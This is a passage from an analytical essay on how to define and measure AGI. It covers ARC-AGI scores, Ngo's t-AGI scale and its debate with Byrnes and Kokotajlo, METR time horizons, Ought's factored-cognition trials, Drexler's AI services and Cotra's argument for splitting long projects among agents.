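By December 2026 machines had more or less beaten these tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

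That last figure matters most for Chollet's definition because it measures efficiency as well as success. It's strong evidence that current systems can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do, at least if you count only the learning that happens after the game begins. A sceptic could also count the enormous amount of text the model was trained on. But people bring a childhood's worth of experience too, and the games are supposed to need only basic knowledge that everybody has. I don't think the definition settles how much of either to count, which is a gap in it.

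ARC Prize doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. It describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Replacing each test once machines pass it is consistent with a definition that covers "any" skill, since a few hundred puzzles can only sample those skills, even if it can look like moving the goalposts. ARC-AGI-4 might be too demanding, because most people rarely invent anything, and a machine could fail a hard test of invention and still learn as well as an ordinary person.

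### What fills the expert's month

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed measuring AGI by time. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. In the comments under Ngo's 2023 post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the length of a task can leave out earlier thinking that the answer depends on. He gave the example of the physicist Edward Witten, who could take one second to answer many string theory questions that were far beyond any AI of the time, because he had built up intuitions over many years.

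Byrnes gave an example from his own career, when he helped to design a strange new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had built up a large set of connected concepts suited to that one device. If somebody suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the good and bad effects and start on ways round the bad ones, even if the question had never come up before. Nothing much like the device existed on the internet, so a model couldn't have learned those concepts by reading. For Byrnes, the ability that mattered was the one he had used to explore the problem and build the concepts.

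Ngo replied that his framework already covers this, because a task that involves spending a month on new lidar research requires a one-month AGI. He thought it unfair to ask a machine the exact questions that one expert has been studying and time only the answer. Byrnes suggested letting Witten choose a question that no AI could answer, since choosing what to explore is part of what people are good at. Ngo answered that an AI could also pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes thought this was cheating, because GPT-4 couldn't have answered Witten's question in a thousand years. For Ngo, the point was to compare a machine that has unlimited time with a person who has a fixed amount.

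Ngo was right about the definition. The month of learning should count as part of the task, so the one-second answer isn't a counterexample. But Byrnes then made a better argument. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing new lidar research might each take a person a month, yet he expected AI to manage the first soon and thought that, without new algorithms, the second was "forever beyond LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become able to do all month-long tasks at once. He still expected the gaps to be shorter than people would otherwise guess, partly because a really good summary also takes a lot of concept-building. By this point they disagreed about a prediction, and "one-month AGI" remained a usable label whoever turned out to be right.

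The prediction that such research is out of reach looks weaker now. Byrnes named building new areas of mathematics as a similar case, and Faisal notes that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof probably needed new concepts, since the problem had been open since 1859. Byrnes could reply that newer training methods are the breakthrough he was asking for, or that mathematics is unusually easy to check. The proof also doesn't show whether the system kept any intuitions it could use the following week.

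In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, and that raw intelligence matters less. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake, then writing instructions for the next pupil, who has never touched the instrument. If he is right, a model could outperform a new employee in the first week and fall behind the same employee within months. Testing the model on separate tasks would not reveal this, even if each task lasted a day.

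### Can notes replace learning?

Developers can work around the problem by giving the model a very long context window, so that it rereads everything that has happened, or by having it write notes to files. They can also use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's context. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". It argues that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. Retrieval fetches facts, which isn't the same as learning from experience. A real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

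The ARC-AGI-3 results from 2026 are a useful test of this. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the adapter preserves its reasoning and compresses long conversations, and both leave the weights unchanged.

| Model | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

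In the right-hand column, the models learned the rules of unfamiliar games and used them almost perfectly with their weights frozen, which is evidence that a system can learn something new without changing its weights. The left-hand column shows how much the models lose when they have to choose what to write down. This fits Patel's saxophone lesson, in which the next pupil gets the instructions but not the feel of playing.

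An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress its context.

A system can still perform well by keeping good notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions. They save confirmed rules, ruled-out guesses and useful scripts in files that outlast a single context window. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, and the system ran without internet access on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's top paper prize with a related approach,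 in which the model can use code to search a record of everything it has seen and done.

Models also seem to be getting better at using notes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard scaffold, well above GPT-6 Astra's score three months earlier. Astra's score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% when ARC Prize raised its reasoning effort from medium to maximum. A stronger model can get more out of the same notes, though Byrnes was surely right when he said in 2023 that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. Some of the improvement may come from better play, which these scores can't separate from better note-taking.

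The games are much smaller than a job. An agent can record everything that happens in one game, and its notes only have to last until that game ends, so the scores don't show whether a model plays its hundredth game better than its first. An accountant's year of work produces far more information than any context window can hold. Some of what the accountant learns, such as which clients need work sooner than they say, may never be written down.

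How much this matters depends partly on the definition. Burnell and colleagues judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, so an agent with excellent files could score well, though they add that a truly adaptable system should be able to learn and retain new skills. *A Definition of AGI* would treat the same files as covering up a missing ability. An employer would probably not care about the mechanism and would ask whether the agent was better at the job in its third month than in its first, which a set of short games can't measure.

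## AGI as the length of task a system can do

Ngo's t-AGI, which beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when only the experts are limited to time t, turns the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI into a scale. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo gave examples of what a system would have to do at each point on the scale:

| t | Tasks at which the system beats most experts |
|---|---|
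| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing a new app, reviewing a scientific paper |
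| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing a new operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

He thought the systems of early 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thought people could almost always split longer projects into parts. One commenter objected that it takes more than a year to become a surgeon or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. If a machine can't learn new professions, people will still have work to do whenever a new profession appears. This is a good objection because learning is hard to split up; a hospital can't get a surgeon by having one person learn anatomy and another learn stitching.

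To describe systems that outdo whole organisations, Ngo added the number of people to the definition. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. When he thinks about superintelligence, he usually has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. This definition is stricter than the one for a t-AGI because the system has to beat *any* group. A (1 month, 1)-AGI has to beat the best person in the world at a month's work, while a one-month AGI only has to beat most experts. Another commenter pointed out that 8 billion people can't practically collaborate on a task for a year, so nobody could run that test. A week-long contest between a machine and ten programmers would be feasible.

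### Why length might be the hard part

Ngo thinks staying coherent over a long time is very difficult. An agent has to keep pursuing the same goal, remember what it has already ruled out and notice when its plan has stopped working. Ngo assumes that evolution selected strongly for this ability, yet people still struggle with it. A commenter doubted that assumption, arguing that abstract thinking is only about 50,000 years old, which gave evolution little time to improve long, complicated planning. If the commenter is right, people's struggles are weak evidence that machines will struggle too.

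Language models have the extra problem of drifting away from their training data, because each action an agent takes changes its next input. A few minutes into a job, that input is probably much like the training data. After several hours, it may be full of the agent's own half-finished code and notes, unlike anything in training. This makes mistakes more likely, and each mistake moves the input further from the training data.

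Training on long tasks is also slow and expensive. One copy of a model can make 1,440 attempts a day at a task that takes a minute, but only twelve a year at a task that takes a month. Running thousands of copies at once produces more data, but it costs more and doesn't shorten an attempt that has to wait for customers or experiments.

Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thought this last obstacle was smaller than it looked. He expected companies to train mostly on shorter tasks and then fine-tune a little on longer ones. He guessed that training AGI would take something like 10²⁹ computing operations, and that people who expected to need a lot of training on long tasks, such as Ajeya Cotra, had something like 10³⁶ in mind, ten million times as much.

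### One system with several values of t

A commenter asked Ngo how to classify a system that is a one-second AGI at some tasks and a one-day AGI at others. The natural answer is to take the longest time at which the system still beats most experts on most tasks. But that time depends heavily on how somebody draws up the list of tasks. Take an invented system with these abilities:

| Kind of task | Longest task at which it beats most experts |
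|---|---|
| Programming | 1 week |
| Mathematics | 1 day |
| Writing reports | 4 hours |
| Using desktop software | 10 minutes |
| Negotiating by email | 1 minute |

If each kind of task counts equally, this is a four-hour AGI, because it wins at three of the five kinds when the tasks take four hours and at only two when they take a day. Splitting "using desktop software" into spreadsheets and online forms, where the system's time is ten minutes for each, lowers t to ten minutes, because the system then wins at only three of six kinds at four hours, which isn't most of them. If a software company instead weights the original five by how often it needs them, and programming makes up 60% of its work, t rises to a week. If "most" means 90%, t is one minute. The system's abilities are the same throughout, so the five separate times are more useful than any single t.

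Real systems are about as uneven as this. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated the length of task that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate. It was 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI notes that a similar analysis based on chess would have given early-1990s machines a task length of hours or days.

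Ngo set the threshold at "most human experts" because most people have so little practice at chess or coding that beating them means little. He doubted that the exact threshold would matter much, but it matters more for very long tasks than for short ones. For example, Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many skilled mathematicians had failed. Most experts would fail even with seven years, so a machine that also failed would match them.

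A literal reading also makes the shortest time limits too easy to pass. Nobody can write an essay in one second, so any chatbot beats an expert who has one second to write one. Ngo's examples show that he means tasks people can reasonably do in time t, so the pool of tasks changes as t grows. A system could therefore pass at one length and fail at a shorter one. It might summarise enormous books better than an expert could in a month and still be bad at ten-minute errands.

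### The computing that Ngo leaves out

Ngo deliberately ignores how much computing power the AI uses, including how many copies run and for how long. He suggests that the principled approach would be to ask what fraction of the world's computing power a task needs. But he expects the main limit to be whether a system can do the task at all, and thinks any system that can will almost always need only a negligible fraction.

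Defining AGI by task length makes sense if the aim is to track what AI can do, but it doesn't specify the budget or whether one model does the work or a thousand copies each try a different approach.

### Steady growth or acceleration

Kokotajlo asked Ngo how long it would take before an AI could pursue goals over several days as coherently as a typical professional. Ngo estimated six or seven years, but called his reasoning "very haphazard". He started from a task length of one second in 2023 and guessed that it would grow tenfold every year and a half. He took a day to be about 10,000 seconds, which is four tenfold steps from one second and would therefore take six years to reach.

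Kokotajlo expected t to grow slowly at first and then accelerate. He wrote down his own guesses beside what he took Ngo's to be:

| Year | Ngo's t, as Kokotajlo guessed it | Kokotajlo's t |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
| 2027 | 500 seconds | Infinite |
| 2029 | 10,000 seconds | |
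| 2032 | 1,000,000 seconds | |

One of his reasons was that an AI that was really good at all 2,000-second (about half-hour) tasks would need only a bit more scaling and tuning to manage much longer ones. The other was that such an AI could do a large part of AI research, which would bring the next improvement sooner. He also used a stricter standard than Ngo, since his figures were for "pretty much all" relevant intellectual tasks. He regretted that the two forecasts wouldn't differ strongly until it was nearly too late to act on the difference.

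The closest thing to a measurement of t is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and the AI only has to complete them, not beat an expert. Both forecasts were far too low by this measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours (more than 17,000 seconds) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

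The result is very different for ordinary computer use. OSWorld tests simple desktop tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.3% on a revised version of the test, while people average 72.4%. Aigazine reports that an agent combining two models reached 72.6% in December 2025, and OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Machines therefore caught up with the average person on two-minute tasks around the start of 2026. That timing fits both Kokotajlo's 100 seconds for 2025 and the 100 seconds for 2026 in Ngo's column, so it can't show who was right.

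The growth rate is a better test of their disagreement. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. The same post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. That hadn't happened by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. (The 12 hours and 70 minutes that Huxiu gave for Astra match Metavert's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.)

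Growth did speed up, as Kokotajlo expected, but then held fairly steady. Ngo's guess works out at between four- and fivefold a year, which was too slow, but he said he could be persuaded to halve the year and a half in it, which would give about 22-fold a year. Kokotajlo's column required a twentyfold rise between 2025 and 2026.

Progress may not be steady even if the length of task AI can do grows by a steady factor. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier speed-up may have come from models moving through this easier range.

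Kokotajlo's view looked weak in August 2025, when GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. But an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 3.1 hours in April 2026, so the curve was only months too early.

There is now better evidence for the mechanism he proposed. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, calculates that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

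The "infinite" in Kokotajlo's table follows from a strict reading of AGI. A system that matches experts at everything matches them no matter how much time they have, so its t has no limit. METR (2026) considers this a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. But the argument shows only that exponential growth never reaches infinity, not that growth is about to accelerate. Exponential growth can still produce a one-year AGI.

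### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo also listed things he thought AI would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025, and some that the best people would still do better.

He predicted that AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes, but this was wrong. Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, a prediction market that invited people to suggest counterexamples, resolved to "no" in January 2026. Because the prediction covered "any" task, a single counterexample was enough to make it false. But the OSWorld scores suggest that the weaker claim that AI would clearly beat people on average would also have failed, even on tasks much shorter than ten minutes.

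His prediction that AI would do better than most peer reviewers was fairly accurate. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in late 2025. The AI system reviewed 22,977 papers, working through each in stages and then criticising its own draft. In a survey of authors and conference reviewers, the AI reviews got higher average ratings than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest lead in spotting technical errors. They were worse than human reviews at keeping minor issues in proportion, and about half of the conference reviewers who answered agreed that the AI had missed points a person would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from the AI. The AI also gave no scores or recommendations, so it did only part of a reviewer's job.

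Ngo expected the best people to remain better than AI systems at robustly pursuing a plan over several days, and he was right. The best measured model at the end of 2025 completed five-hour software tasks only about half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably still couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Ngo was also right that the best people would still lead in scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems. *2025 in AI predictions* records that a forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematics problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, during 2025, and that none did. Ngo's prediction therefore held at its deadline, but it looked out of date less than a year later.

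The prediction that AI would write better multi-step plans than any human is hard to score. Ngo explained that he meant an average across many fields, such as business plans for all the companies that have hired the consultancy McKinsey. A fair test would need companies to follow both the AI and human plans and see which worked. Ngo added that written plans are of limited use, because the best ones often amount to trying something, seeing what happens and trying again.

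Kokotajlo mostly agreed with the list, but thought that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do whatever it still couldn't do at the end of 2025, with manual labour perhaps taking another year or two.

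## AGI as many short tasks organised together

An AI might be able to do a year's work without being a one-year AGI. A building firm can spend five years putting up a tower, although hardly any of its workers do a job that lasts more than a few weeks. If other long projects are like this, a company could do them with an AI that can only do short jobs, by running it hundreds of times and combining the results. Many runs organised together could then amount to AGI before any single run could last a year.

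The claim is that an agent that reliably does every task up to some length, say 80 hours, can do projects of any length with the right orchestration. This requires that the projects can be divided into 80-hour pieces and, if no person helps, that every job in the orchestration, such as finding the pieces and checking the results, also fits within 80 hours. An agent that could do every piece of a project might still be unable to identify the pieces.

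Some jobs split so easily that they hardly count as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. Most big projects fall between the two, and the claim that long work is many short tasks organised together depends on how close those projects are to the maths problems.

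### Amplification and factored cognition

The idea of building a capable system from many short efforts comes partly from AI safety. The researcher Paul Christiano wanted a way to make AI more capable without making it less trustworthy. Commenters on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay* describe his method. Developers start with a model that imitates what a person would do in a short time, such as ten minutes, because it's much easier to collect many ten-minute samples of human work than many ten-year ones. In the "amplification" step, the model gives parts of a question to copies of itself, which can split those parts further. Developers then train a new model to imitate the group's answers, and repeat the process with the new model.

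If every copy consults ten others, the sixth layer down has a million copies, and a million ten-minute efforts add up to about 83 years of full-time work. But it isn't obvious that the copies together can achieve what one person could in 83 years. If they can't, companies will have a strong incentive to build AI in some other way, however trustworthy Christiano's method is.

Ought, a non-profit research group, tested this with people in place of the copies. Ought (2018) called the idea "factored cognition" and asked whether workers "who don't know the big picture" could answer difficult questions by each doing a small piece of the thinking.

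Ben Goldhaber led an early trial in autumn 2018, with help from Ought. In it, 103 programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before a new player took over. They started 40 problems and solved four, spending 48 hours in total, or an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. The relay's poor result may be partly due to uneven effort, since fifteen of the problems had five players or fewer and so got 50 minutes at most. The players also had no practice, and the trial had no proper comparison with people working alone.

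The trial is useful mainly for showing what went wrong. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten-minute turn to read. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On another problem, a one-line bug remained at the end of a chain of 41 players because nobody had time to understand the code well enough to find it.

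Ought then ran trials in which people divided a task into a tree of sub-tasks, and each person saw only one branch. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree, so in March 2019 the group switched from splitting up the work to splitting up the checking of it. In the new trials, two experts read a whole album review and gave a judge competing answers. The judge could read at most 650 characters of the review and had to choose between the answers, knowing that one expert was trying to mislead them. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each one gave a new judge another pair of answers to choose between. The trees still grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 22 participants and 42 sub-questions, and never finished.

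A simpler version worked a little better. Ought (2020) had experts make true or false claims about film reviews and support them with a small tree of sub-claims and quotations. Other experts added quotations against the claims. Each judge saw one step of the argument, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. It accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 55% when judges saw only the claim. However, Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results, and three other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%.

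One of the false claims shows the main problem with splitting. The claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was describing immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review and no short quotation contained enough of them to correct the mistake. A judge who saw only one step therefore could not catch it, although anyone who read the whole review could have.

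These trials are only weak evidence about AI agents that can work for days. Catching up on a project takes about as long in a short shift as in a long one. A player who spends eight minutes of a ten-minute shift reading the notes has two minutes left, while an agent that spends eight of its 80 hours reading still has 90% of its time. Models also read ten pages in seconds. But longer shifts don't guarantee that the notes contain everything the next agent needs.

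### Services and patchworks

Christiano's method splits work among copies of one model. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, instead describes a collection of specialised AI services, such as translation, that can be general as a whole even if no single service is. One of the services would develop new ones whenever the collection lacked something. In slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he says that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

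Drexler's main example is engineering design. One component discusses the product with the client, and another turns the resulting ideas into technical specifications. Others generate possible designs, simulate them and score them, while a library keeps old designs for reuse. He argues that a single AGI would have to do the same jobs internally, so putting them in one model would hide the structure without simplifying it. Companies already work this way. A chemist and a finance manager, for example, can cooperate without sharing most of what they know.

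This partly answers the objection that learning a profession is hard to split into short tasks. The development service can train a new component to do surgery, so no existing component has to learn it on the job. But training a competent surgeon this way is very hard, because the service must use whatever experience the other components recorded, which may leave out much of what a human trainee picks up.

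Ngo also ended his t-AGI scale at one year because longer tasks can be split into parts. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he said, without giving an argument, that the parts don't require "full global context", though people often find it helpful.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that credits Drexler, calls this kind of system a "patchwork AGI". Each agent in it falls short of AGI, but their complementary skills together amount to general intelligence. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report: one coordinates, one searches for news and company filings, one extracts the figures, and one writes code to analyse trends. The example already looks dated, because Ball's coding agents did similar work without a team of specialists.

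The economic argument for a patchwork of agents has held up better. Companies often don't want to pay for the best model when a cheaper specialised one is good enough, so a large market of different agents could develop even if one model could do everything. In that case, though, the patchwork would make AGI cheaper but wouldn't be necessary to achieve it.

A patchwork AGI could emerge without anyone designing it. Agents could find each other through shared communication standards and buy each other's services, and a better orchestrator could suddenly make an existing network much more capable. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people might not notice when this happens. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. This is a reasonable start on an operational definition, but it doesn't specify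 how many fields are enough.

The paper is also inconsistent about what people would do. In one passage, people in a patchwork AGI mainly orchestrate and verify the work. In another, a network that uses human help still qualifies, in a weaker sense, if it sets its own objectives and coordinates the work while people do only narrow expert tasks or physical ones. The second version is the better test, because the whole claim depends on machines being able to orchestrate the work, and they haven't shown this if people do it for them.

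### Cotra's case for splitting long projects

The patchwork hypothesis is mostly about combining different skills, but Ajeya Cotra made an argument specifically about task length. In January 2026, she predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The next month, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to over 100 hours and wondered whether the idea of a time horizon would break down for tasks that take several weeks.

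Her argument starts with a one-hour task, such as fixing one failing test in a program. Splitting this task between people, with one writing a print statement and another reading the error message, would be hopeless because each step depends on everything before it.

An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they constantly affect each other. The rules of the game, for example, depend on how the graphics work. The fastest way to finish is probably for one person to spend the day on it, making many small decisions along the way.

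Splitting up the work starts to help with month-long projects. If a team is building an online shop, somebody can write a design document, and then one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock-control page. Nearly all projects that would take one person several years can and should be split up.

Cotra concludes that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long the way fixing a simple bug is intrinsically an hour long. She compares big software projects to a school maths test with 100 questions, which is 100 thirty-second tasks. A possible exception is a mathematician struggling with one conjecture for a year before a breakthrough, though the Riemann proof suggests that even such problems may be within AI's reach.

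If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on a project of any size. Manager AIs would divide the current goal among worker AIs, and all of them would keep such good records that no agent would need a long-term understanding of the whole project. A human company whose entire staff left every two weeks would probably collapse, but Cotra points out that AIs are much cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and task-tracking than any human team.

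The success of human teams shows that no one person has to do all the work on a long project, but it doesn't show that a project can succeed if everyone forgets the earlier work. When ten people spend a year on a project, each does only a tenth of the work, but many of them are there all year. They remember why the team rejected the first design, and they can ask each other about it. Staff turnover is better evidence, since projects often survive the loss of a few people, though they rarely lose everyone at once.

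Cotra thought the extreme version probably wouldn't fully work, because projects benefit a lot from people who intuitively understand the bigger picture. But she thought it might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects. By then agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), either of which would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and both jobs had unusually precise specifications, so much of the planning was done before the agents started.

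*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* accepts the intuition that an AI capable of a real week's work could chain many such weeks together. But it warns that METR's longer tasks look more like work trials than ordinary work, and that passing a work trial is weaker evidence about an AI than about a person. It also suggests that chaining may work unusually well at AI companies, because few of their projects seem to last much more than a year. If so, chaining could speed up AI research before it does much for other industries.

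### Solo time and team time

The usual measure of a task's difficulty is solo time, how long one person would take to do it. If long projects split well, solo time exaggerates how difficult they are. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, proposed using team time instead, the calendar time a large team would need. The two are about equal for fixing a bug, but the 1,000 maths problems would take one person 1,000 hours, while a team of 1,000 could finish them in one hour.

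METR describes the time horizon as how much "serial human labor" an AI can replace. Serial labour is work in which each step has to wait for the one before, so this is close to team time, even though METR's human baselines come from people working alone. The choice of measure has hardly mattered so far because METR's longest tasks take only about 20 hours, and tasks of that length don't split well.

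For longer tasks, it could matter a great deal. Suppose the longest job an AI can do, measured in team time, doubles every four months, and longer jobs have room for more people. With some invented figures:

| Month | Team time | People who can usefully work at once | Solo time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 1 | 10 hours |
| 4 | 20 hours | 1 | 20 hours |
| 8 | 40 hours | 2 | 80 hours |
| 12 | 80 hours | 5 | 400 hours |
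| 16 | 160 hours | 20 | 3,200 hours |

Team time doubles at every step. Solo time is team time multiplied by the number of people, so it first doubles, then grows fourfold, fivefold and eightfold. The AI improves at a steady rate, but its solo-time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Writing in March 2026, Cotra thought this acceleration should begin around then if Cunningham was right.

How long the acceleration would last depends on how quickly the number of people who can usefully work on a project grows. If that number also doubled at every step, solo time would quadruple, which is faster than before but still exponential. For growth to keep accelerating, the number of useful people has to grow by a larger factor at each step. In the most extreme case, a big enough team could finish any project within a fixed time, such as a year. An AI that could do every job with a team time of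 one year would then have no upper limit on its solo time, which is another way to reach the "infinite" in Kokotajlo's table.

Time horizons were still growing at a steady rate in November 2026, so the acceleration hadn't appeared. This is only weak evidence against Cunningham, because METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and because it excludes tasks that split trivially, for which solo and team time differ most. Team time would also be hard to measure directly, because METR would have to hire a large team instead of one programmer, and the result would depend on how well the team was managed.

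### When the plan is the longest task

Cotra's main doubt is about planning. A six-month project takes one person about 1,000 hours, so agents that can handle 80-hour tasks could do it in 13 pieces. But each agent would know nothing about the rest of the project, so somebody would have to define the pieces very precisely. Cotra guesses that this planning might take two months, or about 330 hours, which is about four times longer than the agents can handle.

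The obvious response is to split the planning as well. Suppose planning a job always takes a third as long as the job. The 330-hour plan needs its own plan, which takes 110 hours and is still too long. Planning that second plan takes about 37 hours, which an agent can manage. The total is about 1,480 hours, including the original 1,000. Each layer of planning is a third the size of the one below it, so the total is always less than one and a half times the original work. A 100,000-hour project would need only seven layers of planning.

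If planning can be split like other tasks, the problem Cotra raises adds work to projects but doesn't make them impossible. The weak point is the 37-hour job, in which the agent has to decide which questions the planners should answer, and in what order, for a project nobody has studied yet. People usually work this out by doing a good part of the planning. If planning is more like debugging, with each decision depending on all the earlier ones, the 330-hour plan can't be split, and an 80-hour agent can't write it.

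Companies use a more practical method and plan in stages. A chief designer might take 60 hours to divide the 1,000-hour project into five parts of 200 hours each and decide how they will connect. Five deputies then plan one part each, which takes them about 67 hours if planning again takes a third as long as the work. The planning takes about 395 hours in total instead of 330, but every job fits within the limit and nobody has to hold the complete plan in mind.

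The risk is that the chief designer has to decide how the parts connect before anyone has worked out the details. In Cotra's browser game, the programmer discovered halfway through that the rules depended on the graphics. *SquidAgent* (2026) similarly reports that when language models write plans for teams of agents, they usually include explicit dependencies between sub-tasks but miss implicit ones, such as shared names, formatting and overall design decisions. A single agent would settle these as it went along.

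Workers can report such problems to a manager, who changes the plan. But the manager has to understand how each change affects the other parts, and may eventually need to know the whole project. The calculation also assumes that each piece is correct, but even small errors could spread from one piece to the next.

Splitting also partly offsets these drawbacks, because a model tends to do worse as its context fills up and a new agent starts with an empty one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares this benefit with the information lost whenever one agent hands work to another, and measures both effects on a bookkeeping task, checking that ledgers agree. Its model predicts that the two effects balance at a task depth of 10 and that splitting does better at depths of 20, 50 and 100. This fits Cotra's view that longer work benefits more from splitting. Bookkeeping is probably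 an easy case, though, because a running balance sums up all the earlier entries in a few figures, while the reasons behind a design are much harder to summarise.

Agents may not need such a good plan. A manager AI could write a rough one in 80 hours, let the workers build from it, see what went wrong, and start again with a better plan. A human team can rarely afford to throw away 1,000 hours of work, but with cheap agents that might cost less than two months of careful planning. This approach would suit software, where a failed test often shows what needs fixing. It would be much less useful for a merger negotiation or a clinical trial, where a failed first attempt can't be thrown away.

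## Does human working time measure difficulty for a machine?

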